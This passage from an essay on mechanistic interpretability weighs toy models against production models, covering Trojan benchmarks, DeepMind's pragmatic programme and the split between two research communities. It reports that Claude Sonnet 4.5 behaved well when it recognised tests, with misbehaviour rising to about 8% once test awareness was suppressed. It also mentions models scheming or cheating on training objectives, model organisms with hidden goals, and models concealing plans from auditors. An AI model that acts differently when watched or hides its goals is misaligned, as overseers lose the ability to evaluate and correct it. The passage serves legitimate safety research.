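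Räuker and colleagues also ranked kinds of evidence. The weakest comes from looking at a picture that excites a neuron and saying what it resembles. Testing a prediction is better, and helping someone do something useful with the model is best. They suggested a benchmark in which one person plants a flaw in a network and others use interpretability tools to find it.

Stephen Casper, a co-author of the survey and a doctoral student at MIT, helped build such a benchmark, which he discussed on AXRP in May 2023. It tests whether the tools can find Trojans, hidden behaviours deliberately put into a network. Because the experimenters plant the Trojan, they know the right answer, as the designers of the 2022 superposition models did, but here the answer is a flaw that an engineer would want to find.

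Casper argued further against toy tasks in a series of essays that year. He argued that the hard part of reverse engineering is thinking of the right mechanism, and that toy tasks make this artificially easy because people already know a simple procedure for them. People use neural networks for problems that they can't solve with such a procedure. He also distrusted how researchers picked their tasks, because someone who can try many tasks and publish one will usually find something that looks good.

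Modular addition partly answers his objection. Everyone knew how to add modulo 113, but that didn't tell anyone that the network would use trigonometry. Similarly, knowing a simple procedure for picking the right name didn't reveal that position would matter more to GPT-2 small than the name itself. In both cases, people who understood the task still had to discover the mechanism. But having a simple answer helped the researchers check their work, and they wouldn't have one for a task such as judging whether a request is harmful. "Interpretability in the Wild", the GPT-2 small study, openly says that it chose an easy behaviour, which makes its claim honest but doesn't make the behaviour more representative.

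Others objected to the demand for usefulness itself. A reader of the forum post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* replied that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* offers a similar defence, comparing engineers who dismiss theories of neural networks to epidemiologists who say they don't need genetics. But it also asks researchers to study problems that matter, not only toy problems chosen to show off a method in the hope that someone else will apply it.

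Casper accepted exploratory work, and praised the research on curve detectors and modular addition as thorough enough to leave little room for doubt. But he complained that exploration made up most of the field's work, and that about six years of circuits research had shown no clear trend towards competitive tools. The comparison with electricity doesn't answer this complaint, because it could excuse any line of research for any length of time. Researchers would answer it better by saying in advance what result would show that a line of toy-model research had failed.

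### Whether reverse engineering can work at all

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott questioned mechanistic interpretability as a whole. As Glitchwire's *Rethinking Mechanistic Interpretability in AI* summarises their argument, a large network is a complex system like the weather. Forecasters don't follow every molecule of air, and it may be just as futile to explain an advanced AI by tracing individual neurons and circuits. If this is right, we learn little about large models by successfully explaining a two-layer transformer.

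However, forecasters use quantities such as pressure and temperature, which summarise the behaviour of huge numbers of molecules. The analogy therefore doesn't settle whether neural networks have similarly useful summaries, or whether researchers could find them by starting with the parts.

Some computations have no such summaries. Engineers design cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data into short codes, so that nobody can find a shortcut through them. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules, is a less extreme case. In general, the only way to learn what a large grid will do after a million steps is to run it. But patterns recur in the grid, and a program that stores and reuses them can run much faster.

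There is reason to think that trained networks have at least some structure of this kind, because they learn from a world that contains dogs, cars and repeated phrases, and a network that reflects these regularities can predict better. Curve detectors and induction heads are examples. But this argument doesn't show that such structure covers most of a model. If language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", as Nikankin and colleagues concluded, then the clean algorithm in the small transformer gives a misleading idea of a typical mechanism.

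Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the recent history as a disappointment of this kind. In its account, methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models by 2024 or 2025. Teams that mapped the same model got different results, and features turned out to be vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God", for example, might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

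That claim is too sweeping about the methods. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet that changed its behaviour as expected, and have found a version of the two-step induction mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The claim is more accurate about the hope of a complete and precise explanation, which no one has achieved for a production model.

### Capable models and measurable tasks

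Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, stopped pursuing that hope as its main aim. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk dated 1 December 2025, Nanda (2025) explained that the team would now look for results it could test on current models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* sets out the full programme.

Under this programme, a project starts from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, which the team calls a North Star. Researchers then choose a proxy task, a task on today's models that measures progress toward the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only if these fail.

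In the team's main example, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a rate of 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. So researchers used a single contrasting pair of prompts to compute a direction in its activations that represented being tested, then subtracted that direction. The measured rate rose to about 8%.

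This didn't require reverse engineering the model, and a sparse autoencoder did no better than the simple direction. Researchers couldn't have used a toy transformer instead of Sonnet 4.5, because a two-layer model doesn't recognise when it is being tested. The 8% figure still calls for caution because, as Google DeepMind points out, researchers have to check that this kind of intervention changes behaviour by removing awareness of the test rather than through some side effect.

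The team gave two reasons for changing course. Models had started to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as scheming and cheating on their training objectives. Progress on full reverse engineering had also disappointed the team, partly because sparse autoencoders left persistent errors and partly because models compensate for the parts that researchers remove. Wang and colleagues had seen this compensation in the backup heads of GPT-2 small.

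The programme still leaves room for curiosity, but the team aims to limit exploration to about two weeks. It then looks for a task that could confirm what it has learned, and moves on if there is none. Under these rules, the months-long study of ten curve neurons would probably have ended early unless the researchers had found such a task.

Google DeepMind still regards more ambitious work as "one bet among several". Its examples of valuable discoveries include the board representation in the Othello model, which was itself a toy model. It also favours model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a hidden goal or some other dangerous trait. These keep the main advantage of synthetic toy models, which is that researchers know the right answer, but they can also hold a conversation. In one study, researchers who didn't know a model's hidden goal practised trying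 to discover it.

When today's models allow only very limited tests of a problem, the team usually prefers to wait for more capable models. Researchers who favour toy models would more likely build a simplified version of the problem now. Waiting avoids the risk of studying the wrong thing, but it leaves less time before the real problem arrives.

Critics of the programme worry about the proxy tasks. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the change but asks how researchers would notice that a task had stopped tracking their real goal. The team had already raised this danger, giving the example of a lie detector that scores well by catching open admissions of lying but misses real deception. It sensibly advises researchers to keep looking for ways the task could mislead, but this depends on someone thinking of the right failure.

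*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* predicts that researchers who measure both how well they understand a model and how well they can change its behaviour will pursue the second at the expense of the first, because it is easier to measure. The team replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as when researchers search for a model's hidden goal or use an explanation to predict which small change to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour. This is a good answer for narrow claims, but it is less clear what task would have measured the value of splitting attention into QK and OV circuits in 2021, a method later researchers used to explain particular heads.

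### Two communities that studied language models

Arguments like these only partly explain who studied what. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups of researchers who analysed language models with similar methods but had little contact. One group, from natural language processing, had published studies of trained language models since 2016, and its workshop, BlackboxNLP, was popular from its start in 2018. By 2019 it had linked attention heads in BERT, a widely used language model from Google, to grammatical structure and tested the link with causal experiments.

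Olah's group came from computer vision, where researchers mostly explained classifiers by highlighting the pixels that mattered for a label. He coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from that approach. When the group moved to language in 2021, other researchers in the field already had similar aims, but the group did not engage with them. Saphra and Wiegreffe report complaints from the older community that newcomers were reinventing its tools. Even steering vectors, which have been used on Sonnet 4.5, draw on earlier research on word vectors, which became very popular in language processing after 2013.

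Other researchers had started with trained language models, so toy models were not the only possible starting point. But Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the circuits group with going further than earlier studies, which had described single attention heads that behaved predictably. The group's work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads work together. The two-layer model was well suited to showing this because it had no MLP layers to obscure what one head passed to the next.

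The two communities stayed apart partly for social reasons. Many of the newcomers came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning, and joined because they worried that AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and some argued against publishing at all in case it helped people build more dangerous systems. The MATS training programme brought in new researchers, and charities gave millions of dollars in grants. The reading lists in popular guides often started with work from 2021 or 2022, so many newcomers read about Anthropic's toy transformers before any of the earlier research on trained models.

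Small models also suited beginners. Nanda trained and released 12 of them, with one to four layers, for people working on his list of problems. In a talk about the list, *Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, he asked how much his audience knew about transformers, with answers ranging from almost nothing to being able to program one. He said his main goal was to excite people about the field. Many of the resulting projects were probably practice as much as research, so a count of toy-model projects would be a poor guide to what experienced researchers thought most important.

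The influence of cost and access is harder to judge. Bricken and colleagues said they chose a one-layer transformer partly because it was cheap to train. But lack of access can't explain Anthropic's first toy transformers, because the company already had large models and software for looking inside them when it published that work. Researchers elsewhere had no such access to the largest models. Some may have turned to toy models for this reason, but this is conjecture, and they could also study open models such as GPT-2 small, as Redwood's team did.

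Speed may also have drawn researchers to small models, though nobody seems to have measured how much it influenced their choices. A researcher can train a small network many times and compare the results, as Chughtai and colleagues did, or remove its attention heads one by one, which Olsson and colleagues did only in their small models.

### Where the positions part

Much of the case for toy models depends on whether mechanisms recur at different sizes. In 2022, Nanda disagreed sharply with Räuker and colleagues about the value of toy models, but both sides treated recurrence as an open scientific question. The answer so far varies by mechanism. Induction heads appear in models of every size tested, while Yin and Steinhardt found very low function-vector scores in the smallest model they studied. Researchers who expect most mechanisms to behave like induction heads have good reason to start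 with small models, but those who expect the mechanisms behind deception to need a capable model do not. Settling this disagreement requires studying larger models too.

People also disagree about whether an explanation has to be complete to be useful. On 80,000 Hours, Olah said that at best, researchers would understand everything in a powerful model and could be sure that nothing in it was unsafe. If that failed, they might understand one part well enough to tell whether the model was manipulating someone. If that failed too, they might still catch some problems some of the time, which would give them a second chance to build the system properly.

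By July 2025 Nanda had moved towards the lower end of this range. In his interview with Rob Wiblin, he suggested that it should help to pick up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, as long as other safety methods fill the gaps. This is not enough to rule out danger. If researchers can explain 95% of a network, the plan to deceive them might be in the other 5%. Some people reply that something so important is unlikely to end up there by chance, so the model would have to be actively hiding it. That is some comfort with today's models, but many of these researchers fear a model that does hide things from its auditors.

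This disagreement affects which models people study. People who want a complete explanation have to start with networks that can be explained completely, which so far has meant ones like the network that adds modulo 113. For those who only need to raise the chance of catching a problem, a crude tool that works on Sonnet 4.5 is more useful than a perfect explanation of the addition network.

Urgency supports the same conclusion. The Google DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives special weight to the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive in two to five. A researcher who expects to have decades has time to learn from simple cases first. The team argues that quick feedback helps even then, because most long-term progress consists of shorter steps. Defenders of toy models could agree but still disagree about which models give the best feedback, since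 a researcher using a synthetic model can find out within hours that an explanation is wrong.

Researchers have not settled on one answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, treat the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six approaches. The other four concern how models learn, what in their history causes their behaviour, whether they can interpret themselves, and how to automate interpretability work. The review says it is unclear whether current methods can deal with failures that behavioural tests miss, and its open problems include when anyone needs to understand a mechanism at all. It uses induction heads as a case study in three chapters, on features, circuits and learning.
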